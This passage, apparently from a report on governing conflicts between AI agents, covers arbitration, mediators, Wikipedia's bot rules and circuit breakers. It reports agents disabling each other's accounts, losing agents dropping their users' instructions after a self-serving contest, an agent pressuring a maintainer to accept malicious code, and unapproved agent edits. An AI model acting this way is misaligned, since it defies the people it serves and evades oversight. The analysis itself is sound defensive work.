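| 600 hours | 500 | 520 | 600 |

Suppose agent A proposes 400 hours, agent B proposes 600, and the arbiter thinks 520 is fair. If the arbiter splits the difference between the two proposals, B gains 50 hours by raising its demand to 700. Both sides then have a reason to hold out instead of compromising, which economists call the chilling effect. Under final-offer rules, the arbiter must pick whichever proposal is closer to its own estimate. B would win with 600 but lose with 700, because 520 is closer to A's 400 than to 700.

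Bazerman and Farber, in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, found that the parties' offers influenced awards, but that arbitrators gave more weight to the facts when the offers were far apart. An extreme demand therefore gains less than it would if arbitrators simply split the difference. In *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, Farber and Bazerman (1986) asked practising arbitrators to decide 25 hypothetical cases under both conventional and final-offer arbitration. Their decisions were consistent with the idea that a final-offer arbitrator picks the proposal closest to what they consider appropriate, and what they considered appropriate was much the same under either procedure.

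#### Why final offers don't meet in the middle

Final-offer arbitration punishes extreme demands, but it doesn't push the two sides all the way to agreement. Neither knows exactly what the arbiter will think fair. Let *a* be A's offer, *b* be B's demand and *m* be the midpoint between them. If *F*(*m*) is the probability that the arbiter's fair figure is below *m*, B can expect

*aF*(*m*) + *b*(1 − *F*(*m*))

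When the sides are evenly matched, B wins half the time, so demanding one more hour gains half an hour on average. But it also moves the midpoint up by half an hour, which lowers B's chance of winning by *f*(*m*)/2, where *f* is the probability density. Losing costs B the whole gap, *b* − *a*. The gain and the loss balance when

*b* − *a* = 1/*f*(*m*)

For a normal distribution, the gap between the final offers is about 2.5 standard deviations. Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, used a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 60, which gives final offers of 425 and 575. If the standard deviation doubled, the gap would double to about 300.

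Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, showed that greater uncertainty about the arbiter pushes the final offers further apart but also widens the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to a ruling. The side that dislikes risk more makes a more moderate offer and is more likely to win, but it tends to do worse in any negotiated settlement.

In many disputes between agents, no option lies between the two proposals. If a server can run either a Rust program or a Go program but not both, even a conventional arbiter may have to pick one. But it could also order a solution that neither agent proposed, such as a second server. A final-offer arbiter can only choose between the agents' proposals, which is a good reason to prefer conventional arbitration for technical conflicts.

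### Which procedure leaves more disputes?

Most laboratory results don't support the hope that the risk of final-offer arbitration would frighten people into settling. *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990) used the same distribution of fair awards in each system to compare the rules alone. Final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) puts the gap at about 10 percentage points.

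Dickinson pointed out a weakness in this comparison. People in the conventional system had seen 100 past awards, while those in the final-offer system had seen pairs of offers and the winner of each, so the two groups may have formed different ideas of how unpredictable the arbiter was. In his own experiment, 48 pairs of students bargained for 20 rounds, and everyone saw the same kind of table before each form of arbitration. Conventional arbitration again had fewer disputes than final-offer arbitration, but the difference was statistically significant only in some analyses, and not when he controlled for each pair's history and composition.

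He also tested a hybrid that Brams and Merrill designed. If the figure the arbiter considers fair falls between the two offers, the closer offer wins. Otherwise, the arbiter imposes its own figure. In theory, this should make the offers converge, but the hybrid had the highest dispute rate of all the procedures he tested.

Dickinson attributes this to optimism. In related experiments, people saw past awards that averaged about 500, yet the side that wanted a low award expected 466 and the side that wanted a high one expected 524. If both sides care only about the average result, they will settle only if a dispute would cost them, in total, more than the 58-unit gap between their expectations. None of these studies tested whether language models are similarly optimistic. A harness could test this by asking each agent to predict the ruling before the hearing.

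This result doesn't always hold. In Kritikos's *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, about 10% of negotiations ended in dispute without arbitration, compared with a third under conventional arbitration. Final-offer arbitration raised the dispute rate only slightly above the rate without arbitration, and 80% of negotiations ended in an equal split.

Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Dorobiala and colleagues compared two versions of final-offer arbitration with conventional arbitration, giving one player more information than the other about the facts of the case. When the players had to stop negotiating before they submitted their offers, disputes were 15 percentage points more common than in conventional arbitration. When they could still settle after seeing each other's offers, disputes were 4 points less common, too small a difference to show a clear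 advantage. Most earlier experiments used the first version, but the American Arbitration Association's default rules resemble the second. A harness that uses final offers should therefore reveal them and let the agents try again to agree before the arbiter chooses.

### Does easy arbitration invite disputes?

Critics argue that people bargain less seriously when an arbiter will settle the dispute for them, and that they come to depend on arbitration. Researchers call this dependence the narcotic effect. Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, tested for it by having pairs of students divide 100 chips in each of 12 rounds. Pairs who failed to agree received nothing if there was no arbiter and an average of 45 chips each if there was one, so with an arbiter they lost about 10 chips between them.

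The last two columns of the table multiply the dispute rate by that cost.

| | Disputes, rounds 1–6 | Disputes, rounds 7–12 | Average loss, rounds 1–6 | Average loss, rounds 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arbiter | 18% | 7% | 18 chips | 7 chips |
| Arbiter | 37% | 22% | 4 chips | 2 chips |

Arbitration did produce more disputes, as the critics say, but the pairs still lost far less. This calculation leaves out the arbiter's costs and assumes that a ruling is as good as an agreement. Bolton and Katok note that a real arbiter may know less than the parties about what each needs.

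As people gained experience, their dispute rate fell by 63% without an arbiter and 40% with one, so arbitration slowed their learning but didn't stop it. They learned mainly from past disputes, while past agreements had little effect. An agent that starts each task with no memory of previous disputes can't learn this way unless the harness gives it a record of them.

Owners could discourage needless referrals by making arbitration less attractive. Ashenfelter and colleagues found fewer disputes when awards in conventional arbitration were less predictable, but deliberately making an arbiter erratic would be a bad way to discourage referrals. Deducting a fee from the referring agent's computing budget would be more transparent, although it could also stop a small agent from challenging a large one. The fee should be refunded if the agent wins.

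The objection that an arbiter could replace voluntary agreements is weaker when the agents would otherwise fight. In the migration experiment, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 reached few such agreements. Mythos 5 almost always reached a truce, so an arbiter that stepped in too early could interrupt a settlement.

### The game-theory mediator

In everyday use, a mediator can only help people agree, but game theorists use the word for something closer to an arbiter. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by Monderer and Tennenholtz in which the mediator announces its plan, and each player then chooses whether to let the mediator move for them or to act for themselves.

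Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual points: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. The mediator's plan has two rules:

- If both players delegate, it cooperates for both.
- If only one delegates, it defects for that player.

The table shows a player's points for each combination of choices.

| Your choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
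|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If the other player delegates, you get 3 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating on your own. The same is true for the other player, so joint delegation is an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Delegating is also at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player does.

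The 5-point temptation no longer matters, because nobody can defect against a player whose mediator is cooperating. But mutual defection is also still an equilibrium. If you expect the other player to defect, you get 1 point whether or not you delegate, so you gain nothing by delegating.

A mediator for the migration agents could promise to stop all three and pick one language at random if they all delegated the decision to it. Each agent would then have a one-in-three chance of completing its task, which is better than an endless fight. An agent that expected to win by force would still refuse. The mediator should also be careful how it responds to a refusal, because "defecting" on a real server could mean locking someone out. It could instead make the server read-only, which would prevent the refusing agent from winning but wouldn't attack it.

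### Tests of mediators and contracts with language models

Tewolde and colleagues tested this kind of mediator with six language-model players, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without extended reasoning. The models, instructed to maximise their own points, played four games in which each player could gain by acting selfishly but everyone did better if they cooperated. Each model proposed a mediator, the models voted, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator.

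The same study tested contracts, which impose payments between players depending on their moves. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a contract could make a lone defector pay the cooperator 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator would then earn 2 points instead of 5, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating against a defector would earn 3 instead of 0, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Any payment above 2 points would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does.

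In the next table, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to better-scoring models.

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with a new partner each round | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
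| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The improvement came from changing the rules, since the models had no instruction to be kind. For agents that serve different people, changing the rules is therefore more useful than appealing to goodwill. In contrast, when Anthropic let agents talk during a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

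Weaker models used the mediator badly. GPT-4o scored 0.24 with it, compared with about 0.86 for Claude and both versions of Gemini. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but picked at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". The models also designed some faulty mediators. Joint delegation was an equilibrium under 80–89% of the proposals in the prisoner's dilemma and a game about trust, and that share was about a fifth lower in the other two games. Voting helped because the group needed only one good proposal.

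The mediator's job was easy in these games because the software knew every player's move and could always carry out the plan. On a shared server, an arbiter would still have to establish who had broken a contract. Payments also require each agent to have something the other side wants.

### The tournaments that Mythos 5 agents arranged

Some Mythos 5 agents held contests to settle the migration dispute without an outside party. They compared the performance of their programs, and the winner took over the codebase. In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust agent won, and the Go and TypeScript agents kept to the agreement and stopped following their users' instructions.

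The Rust agent had looked for criteria that would favour its own language, and in its reasoning it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". The contest could be unfair even if the measurement were accurate, because choosing to measure speed rather than, say, ease of maintenance could decide the result before anyone ran a program.

Speed also had no clear connection to the dispute, since each user had asked for a particular language, not the fastest one. The losing agents still treated a performance result as permission to abandon their users' requests.

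The contests solved one hard problem of arbitration, since the losers accepted the result without anyone forcing them to. An owner could keep this advantage by choosing the criterion before the agents start work, or by having the harness draw it at random from an approved list. Picking the winning agent at random would be even harder to manipulate, but it would ignore any difference in quality. Under any of these methods, the result should be provisional until the affected owners confirm it.

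### AI models as judges

Anthropic has used an AI arbiter for a narrower decision, whether a reported security flaw was real and new. It had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects for flaws and review one another's findings before a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on each. The groups found 266 flaws with Mythos Preview and 41 with Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't report how often the arbiter was wrong, so these totals are weak evidence of how good its rulings were. The agents also had less at stake than in the migration experiment, because rejecting one finding didn't prevent an agent from completing its task.

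A language model that judges two submissions may favour one because of its position in the prompt, which is called an order effect. The harness can check for this by asking for a second ruling with the order reversed and accepting the result only if both rulings agree. If an arbiter chooses the first submission 60% of the time when two cases are equally strong, and the two rulings are independent, each side wins both about 24% of the time. The check removes the unfair advantage, but the other 52% of these close cases go to a person.

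A judge may also prefer text written by its own model, which would matter most if only one side used that model. Using a third model as the judge and converting both submissions to a standard form would reduce the risk, although the converted text might still contain clues to its origin. The same model can easily end up as both judge and party. Tewolde and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5.2 to classify the reasons that models, including GPT-5.2 itself, gave for their moves, though these labels didn't decide who won.

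False evidence can also mislead an AI judge. In Anthropic's test with a lying source, it often misled the Sonnet models. An arbiter should therefore check claims against the system's records and run the disputed programs itself where it can.

### Human and AI arbiters

A human arbiter is the better choice when the dispute is about what the owners want, because an owner can change the instructions that caused the dispute. An AI arbiter can change them only if the owners have authorized it in advance.

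The main limit on using human arbiters is how many are available. If each case takes 20 minutes, one person can decide 24 in an eight-hour day, and 1,000 disputes a day would require about 42 people. Hurried arbiters might approve whatever the most persuasive agent suggests.

Agents can also pressure people. Anderson describes a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project while trying to spread malicious code. A maintainer decides which changes a project accepts, so this is close to an agent lobbying its arbiter. Human parties do something similar. Ashenfelter and Dahl (2003), in *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents*, studied a real final-offer system in which nearly everyone came to hire expert representatives, mainly to sway the decision. Agents can produce arguments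 with almost no effort, so the harness should limit the length of each submission whether the arbiter is a person or a model.

AI arbiters can handle many more cases, but adding more of them doesn't necessarily improve the rulings. Suppose each of three arbiters is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong in only about 2.8% of cases, but if they are copies that make the same errors, the majority will still be wrong 10% of the time. Anderson's argument for using monitors from a different model family applies even more strongly to arbiters, because a mistaken ruling takes effect, while a mistaken alarm may only waste someone's time.

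An AI arbiter is a reasonable choice for frequent, reversible decisions such as the order of jobs in a queue. It could also make a temporary ruling in a more serious conflict, as long as it preserved both sides' work for a person to review. People should make any ruling that would permanently delete work or cancel an owner's instruction.

Owners can measure how well an AI arbiter works by having people decide a random sample of its cases without seeing its rulings. The sample should include cases that nobody appealed. If two agents share the arbiter's mistaken assumption, neither will appeal, so judging the arbiter by appeals alone would make it look more accurate than it is.

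## What happened when Wikipedia used all three remedies?

Wikipedia combines detection, compulsory pauses and binding decisions, and real fights between its automated editing programs (bots) have been rare. In the most careful count, at most 4% of the edits in which one bot undid another's work were part of a conflict, and the true share was probably about 0.5%. It is unclear how much each remedy contributed, because Wikipedia uses them together. Nearly all of this evidence is about people and simple bots that follow fixed rules. The known cases with AI agents involve editing without permission, not fights between agents.

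### The three-revert rule

In an edit war, editors who disagree about a page repeatedly override each other's changes. Wikipedia's edit warring policy forbids an editor from making more than three reverts on a single page within 24 hours. Undoing any part of someone's work counts as a revert, even if the editor undoes something different each time. Administrators (volunteers with extra powers) usually treat a fourth revert made just after the 24 hours as edit warring too.

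The rule applies even to editors who are right, so an administrator can stop the fight without first deciding whose version is better. Most of the exceptions cover urgent repairs, such as removing obvious vandalism, clear copyright violations or poorly sourced claims about living people.

A limit on reverts doesn't produce a fair winner by itself. Suppose editor A adds a paragraph, B removes it, A restores it, and they continue until each has used three reverts. A's paragraph is still on the page, because adding it didn't count as a revert, and B now has to give way or break the rule. If a friend takes over from B, their side gets three more reverts. The policy limits this by counting all of one person's accounts together and by letting administrators act before anyone reaches the limit. Some pages and editors are limited to one revert or none at all.

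Someone has to notice an edit war in the page's public history and report it, because Wikipedia doesn't detect violations automatically. An administrator then decides what to do.

### Blocks and page protection

An administrator can block an editor who breaks the rule, usually for 24 hours the first time and for longer after repeated violations. An editor who broke the rule by mistake can undo their own last revert, and the administrator may then decide not to block them. Administrators shouldn't normally use their powers in a dispute they are part of.

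Page protection limits who can edit a page, regardless of who was at fault. Wikipedia's protection policy reserves it for disruption that blocks and other means can't prevent, so that as many pages as possible stay open to editing. Full protection also has drawbacks, because it keeps whichever version was live and shuts out editors who had nothing to do with the dispute.

Some Wikipedians distrust pauses meant only to calm people down. Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's sister site for images and other media, doesn't condone "cool-down" blocks in its blocking policy. In a 2007 debate on the talk page of Wikipedia's blocking policy, one editor argued that such blocks "only heat things up". One editor's experience isn't a study, but it is a reason not to assume that a forced break calms people.

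### Discussion and the Arbitration Committee

Once the reverting stops, the editors are supposed to discuss their disagreement on the article's talk page. If they can't agree, they can ask a neutral editor for a third opinion or invite the wider community to comment. These discussions decide what the article says.

The Arbitration Committee handles the most difficult disputes. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, compare it to a supreme court for the English-language edition. It normally rules on editors' behavior and leaves the content of articles to the community. In May 2009, for example, its members voted 10 to 1 to block all internet addresses belonging to the Church of Scientology, after disputes over Scientology articles that had begun in earnest in 2005.

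A committee like this could have punished the agents in Anthropic's migration experiment for sabotage, but it wouldn't have chosen a programming language for the server.

### Separating the effects of the remedies

The rules describe what administrators can do, but not how often edit wars resume after a block. Comparing blocked editors with unblocked ones would be misleading, because administrators are more likely to block people in the worst disputes. A fairer comparison would be between similar edit wars that differ in how quickly an administrator happened to respond.

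In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG, a bot that removes vandalism from Wikipedia, stopped working four times, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker found in *When the Levee Breaks* that reverting took almost twice as long overall while the bot was down, though people and other tools eventually did most of the work it had missed. This suggests that automatic detection speeds up a response even when many volunteers are watching. But vandalism is easier to recognise than a dispute between two editors who both mean well.

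### Separate rules for bots

Bots face stricter rules than people. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers, must approve a bot for a specific task before it may edit articles. The operator has to describe the task, and Wikipedia's bot policy requires them to disclose whether the bot runs automatically, how often and at what rate. Anyone can raise a concern, and the group can withdraw its approval if the operator doesn't respond adequately. Any administrator can also block a bot immediately if it malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task. The English edition had about 1,250 administrators when Geiger and Halfaker wrote.

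New bots usually start with a short trial. In a 2008 discussion on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page, an editor described waking up to find that a faulty bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. Another editor replied that trials typically stopped at 50 or 100 edits. At that bot's speed, a 50-edit trial would have ended after about six minutes, limiting the damage even if no one was awake to stop the bot.

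### How many bot reverts were fights?

*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) examined bots in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010, treating systematic reverting as a sign of conflict. Over the decade, each bot on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, while people reverted other people an average of three times. The bot average was 185 in Portuguese and 24 in German. Some bots reverted each other for years, which the paper attributed to poor coordination between bot owners.

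The averages are high partly because bots make so many edits. On the English Wikipedia, about 0.2% of bots' edits reverted other bots, while 7.9% of people's edits reverted other people. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledged that the higher averages didn't mean bots fought more than people.

Geiger and Halfaker disputed that these reverts showed conflict. They collected 561,936 cases from seven language editions between 2001 and 2016 in which one bot reverted another bot's edit to an article. In about 94% of them, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on that article. Half of the reverts came more than 62 days after the original edit.

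Two kinds of maintenance, updating links between language editions and fixing double redirects, accounted for 95.8% of the total. A double redirect occurs when an old title sends readers to a second old title instead of straight to the article. In February 2009, for example, an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States by adding spaces around the dash. Within five hours, Xqbot had updated a redirect to match. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and a bot called DarknessBot changed the redirect back. This edit restored the earlier text exactly, so it counted as a revert of Xqbot, even though both bots were doing the same job and only the human editors disagreed.

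The two studies also seem to conflict on how often bots retaliated, but they measured it differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues looked at each pair's reverts across all articles. Among pairs with any reverts on the English Wikipedia, they found that 46% of bot pairs had reverted each other, compared with 9% of human pairs. Geiger and Halfaker instead looked for a reply on the same article. Two bots that each fix thousands of pages can easily revert each other on different pages without ever going back and forth on the same one.

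### Mistaking upkeep for conflict

Even an exchange of reverts on one page was usually harmless. Geiger and Halfaker looked for pairs of bots with more than one revert on the same article, counting only reverts made within 180 days of the original edit. Their figures add up to 30,642 such reverts, of which only 3,007 were known conflicts, had "revert" in the bot's description of its edit, or didn't fit any known type. About 90% of alarms based on this pattern would therefore have been false. Counting mutual reverts worked much better for finding disputes between people, so a monitor needs testing on the kind of editor it will watch.

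The 0.5% estimate comes from the 3,007 reverts. The 4% figure is a more cautious upper limit that doesn't use the filters for time and repetition. Both depend on the descriptions that bots leave with their edits, which Geiger and Halfaker sorted using more than 60 text patterns and then checked by sampling. Those descriptions can be wrong. For example, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references, but the bot still described these edits as rescuing sources. Geiger and Halfaker were experienced Wikipedians, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs the site. That helped them understand the edits but may have made them more sympathetic to Wikipedia's rules. They published their data and code so that others could check the results.

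Counting reverts can even make a solution look like more conflict. In March 2013, a bot called Addbot removed 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days. Wikipedia had moved the links between languages to a central database, and the Bot Approvals Group had approved removing the old ones. Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that moving the links had ended most of the conflict they had observed, yet reverts between bots peaked that year.

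A monitor for AI agents could avoid some of these mistakes by checking what changed between two reverts. The redirect bots were responding to a new article title, not to each other. A real conflict is more likely if nothing relevant changed except the agents' own edits.

### Real conflicts between bots

Geiger and Halfaker did find some real conflicts.

| Bots | Cause | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
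| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Mathbot wrote links in a long form that FrescoBot shortened | 41 reverts in 30 months | A developer fixed it after someone raised it |
| AnomieBOT and CyberBot II | CyberBot II's bug broke references that AnomieBOT then repaired | 41 reverts in 4 days on one page | CyberBot II's developer stopped it and fixed the bug |
| RussBot and Cydebot | An administrator updated the instructions for only one of them | Brief | RussBot's developer corrected the other instruction |
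| Mathbot and several link-fixing bots | Their developers disagreed about which links an index should contain | Two months of debate | The community agreed on two separate sets of lists |

In the first three cases, the developers didn't disagree about the goal. RussBot and Cydebot are the closest match to the migration agents, because both correctly followed their instructions, which conflicted. The last case ended with a compromise that gave each side a place for its version, much as a second server could have done for the migration agents.

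AnomieBOT and CyberBot II made about ten reverts a day between them, so both would have exceeded a limit of three a day on the first day. Mathbot and FrescoBot averaged fewer than two reverts a month and would never have reached that limit. A monitor therefore needs to count reverts over a long window as well as a short one.

Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every bot conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found, but 962 of the suspicious reverts remained unclassified, so there may have been unresolved conflicts among them. Nobody noticed the conflict between Mathbot and FrescoBot for more than two years.

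### AI agents on Wikipedia

In 2025, the English Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. In March 2026, it extended the guideline to cover using them "to generate or rewrite" articles, according to Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026). Editors may still use them for copy-editing and translation. The new rule has no penalties of its own, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that repeated misuse can lead to a suspension and eventually a permanent ban, which the editor can appeal.

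That month, Wikipedia also blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist, which had been writing articles without bot approval. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies its operator as Bryan Jacobs, a technology executive. According to Gizmodo, the agent wrote on its blog that it had been told to edit Wikipedia but had chosen the articles itself. It called the block fair but complained about how editors had questioned it. One editor had also tried a "killswitch" intended to stop agents that use Anthropic's Claude models. The existing bot rules justified the block, although they were written for simpler programs.

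In a more serious case, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2026 that agents it believed belonged to OpenAI had made unapproved edits. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the edits weren't on pages that general readers would see. The agents had also tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. But it had to investigate whose agents they were, because operators disclose their names only when they apply for approval.

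### What could work for AI agents

The most useful feature to copy may be Wikipedia's separation of editing from punishing. Ordinary editors can overwrite each other's text, but the old version stays in the page history, and only an administrator can block someone. The migration agents, by contrast, could disable one another's accounts. If only the harness or a person could do that, agents could still fight over a file, but escalating would be harder.

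A public record of changes would also work well for AI agents, especially if each entry included the agent's task and its owner's name. Several bot conflicts ended when someone contacted a developer who could change the program. The approval process could work too, with a short trial before an agent gets access to a shared system. Limits on reverts should apply to the owner, as Wikipedia applies them to people rather than accounts. Otherwise, an owner with ten agents would get 30 reverts while a rival with one agent would get three.

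Longer blocks for repeat offenders may have less effect on agents than on people. A person may want to protect a reputation built over years, but an agent that starts each task without memory has no record of its last block. Its owner does have that record, so the harness could respond to repeated conflicts by reducing access for all of that owner's agents.

Wikipedia's rules are also designed for a human pace. Agents that finish a round every minute could use up three reverts each in about three minutes and then have to wait almost a day. A freeze that lasts until someone makes a decision would suit agents better.

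On Wikipedia, volunteers do the work of making that decision. The debate over Mathbot's lists ran to 17,500 words and involved dozens of people. Agents could produce disputes much faster than volunteers could discuss them, so the agents' owners would need to agree in advance how to settle routine cases.

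## Who can impose a pause or a ruling on agents with different owners?

An organisation that runs all the agents can pause them and enforce a ruling by itself. When the agents have different owners, an outsider can do this only if the owners have agreed beforehand, usually by joining a platform whose operator can cut off access. On the open internet, each owner can stop only its own agents. Researchers have proposed circuit breakers, contracts and courts for such cases, but these designs remain largely theoretical. Most of the evidence for them comes from financial markets and human institutions, although contracts have improved cooperation between language models in simple games.

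### Three settings

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute classify systems of agents into three settings, based on the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share. The table applies these settings to an escalating cycle.

| Setting | Who can see the whole cycle | Who can stop it | Who can enforce a ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | The organisation, if it combines its agents' logs | The organisation | The organisation |
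| Several organisations share agreed rules | The platform's operator or a shared monitor | The operator, on its own platform | An arbitrator named in the agreement, with the operator's help |
| No one governs the whole | Nobody, by default | Each owner, for its own agents | Nobody, by default, though a court may bind an owner it can identify |

Whether a system has one owner or several depends on who deploys the agents, not on how capable they are, and this can change without an owner noticing. A shop may build a customer-service agent for human customers and test it as a system the shop fully controls. Once a customer sends their own agent, the system has two owners, and the shop can't force the customer's agent to disclose that it is an agent.

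### When one organisation governs every agent

An organisation that writes all the agents' instructions, grants all their permissions and controls the shared systems still has to deal with loops. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers only this setting, and it lists conversational loops among the ways communication between agents fails.

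Reid and colleagues (2026) recommend giving human reviewers the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to tools and undo actions that aren't yet final. Stopping one agent may not be enough, because any sub-agents it has started can keep running. The shutdown signal should pass down to all of them, and each agent should have an expiry time in case the signal fails.

They also suggest a maximum workload for each reviewer. The system would slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers when that limit was exceeded. This kind of pause could protect oversight even if the agents were behaving normally, because it is triggered by the length of the human review queue.

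An organisation with full control may still be slow to use it. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and a Claude agent created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. According to Reid and colleagues, each agent had wasted more than eight hours by the time a person ended the search.

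This was a loop rather than an escalating cycle, but it suggests that disclosure may not be enough to stop agents, because these agents had the correct information and carried on anyway. The operator eventually banned o3 for repeatedly spreading false information, but the ban could apply only on its own platform.

### When several organisations share rules

Agents with different owners may contribute code to the same open-source project or set prices for different sellers in the same marketplace. An agreement binds the owners, and the shared software can enforce parts of it.

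Each owner can read only its own agents' logs, so a cycle that crosses between organisations may be invisible to all of them. Reid and colleagues propose a monitor that combines data from all the agents. Competitors may hesitate to share that data, but they may need to share only patterns. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the payment-messaging network, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns rather than customer data. The trial didn't involve conflicts between agents, but it suggests that competitors can cooperate in this way.

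One proposal for markets that agents could destabilise by all reacting at once is to use circuit breakers that respond in stages. A monitor would measure, for example, how many agents switch sellers together, and then limit or pause their activity. The same proposal includes a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting action.

A delay gives people time to respond, but it may not make the swings smaller. Suppose 1,000 shopping agents choose the same energy supplier because it is the cheapest. If every agent has to wait ten minutes, all 1,000 orders still arrive together, based on a price that is now ten minutes old. If each agent instead waits a random time of up to ten minutes and checks the price again before ordering, about 100 are ready to order each minute. The supplier can raise its price gradually, and later agents can keep their current suppliers.

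There is little evidence for either the delay or the circuit breakers. Reid and colleagues cite a paper on the economics of AI agents to support the delay. They support the circuit breakers mainly by comparing them with those on stock exchanges, where the results are mixed. They report no test of either control on AI agents, and they present their controls as options rather than prescriptions.

A simulation called GovSim provides evidence that some limit is necessary. Language models that shared resources such as fisheries and pastures usually exhausted them quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available. Elinor Ostrom's research on human communities found that shared resources can survive if people monitor their use, enforce quotas and apply sanctions in stages. This supports a graduated response more directly than the stock-market comparison does, but she studied humans, who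 act more slowly than AI agents.

#### Making a decision final

An organisation can't on its own reverse a deal once another organisation has acted on it, for example by shipping the goods. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest a clearance period, during which the deal isn't final and either agent's owner can intervene.

In one hypothetical example, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then realises that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it agrees to pay more than the company now allows. A clearance period would give the company time to stop the purchase before a dispute arose.

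For disputes that still arise, the agreement should name the arbitrators, define what counts as evidence and set a deadline for cancelling. It should also establish whose interpretation of the rules is final, because otherwise each owner can insist that its own agent behaved correctly. The operator can enforce a ruling by suspending the losing agent, as long as that agent needs the platform.

### When nobody governs the whole

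An owner whose agent deals with strangers on the open internet can control only its own side. The owner can cap the agent's speed, spending and tool use, and decide in advance when the agent should withdraw. Withdrawal ends the exchange, because a cycle needs replies from both sides. But the other agent may keep whatever they were competing for, so this approach can penalise the more cautious owner.

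A runaway exchange can also spread across several platforms, and no single operator can then halt it. Reid and colleagues pointed out in an August 2026 study that the parts of a solution already exist separately. Financial exchanges halt trading, software registries withdraw faulty releases, and computer emergency teams coordinate responses to attacks. They wrote that no standards body had brought the operators together to combine these methods for agents, and that it was unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt across platforms.

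### Circuit breakers in a closed market

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose that agents trade in a separate market instead of an open setting. The market would have controlled connections to the outside world and admit only registered agents. They mainly worry that a network of limited agents could together develop general intelligence, the ability to do any task that people routinely do, before anyone recognised it. The market's circuit breakers would also guard against more ordinary chain reactions.

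A circuit breaker could trip if transactions between agents suddenly increased, if one group took an unusual share of the resources, or if agents began creating new tools much faster than before. The mildest responses would raise the cost of transactions or limit requests for only particular agents or one part of the market. The most severe would pause all non-essential agent activity across the system. Tomašev and colleagues give no numerical thresholds and don't say which activity counts as essential.

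A halt would automatically send the problem for analysis. Full operation could resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The system would also need to track work that a stopped agent had delegated to others, and have a safe way to resume if the halt was a mistake.

These triggers would miss many escalating cycles. The agents in Anthropic's migration experiment weren't trading, and the two Amazon booksellers changed their prices about once a day. Neither conflict would have caused a noticeable jump in a large market's transactions. A breaker for such conflicts would also have to track whether agents are reverting each other's changes and how severe their actions are.

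Tomašev and colleagues describe their framework as a plan for a future large-scale network and say many of its measures are not yet fully developed in practice. One way to test a breaker would be to put agents from several organisations in a shared trial environment. Reid and colleagues report that a number of initiatives are developing such environments.

### Contracts, deposits and a court

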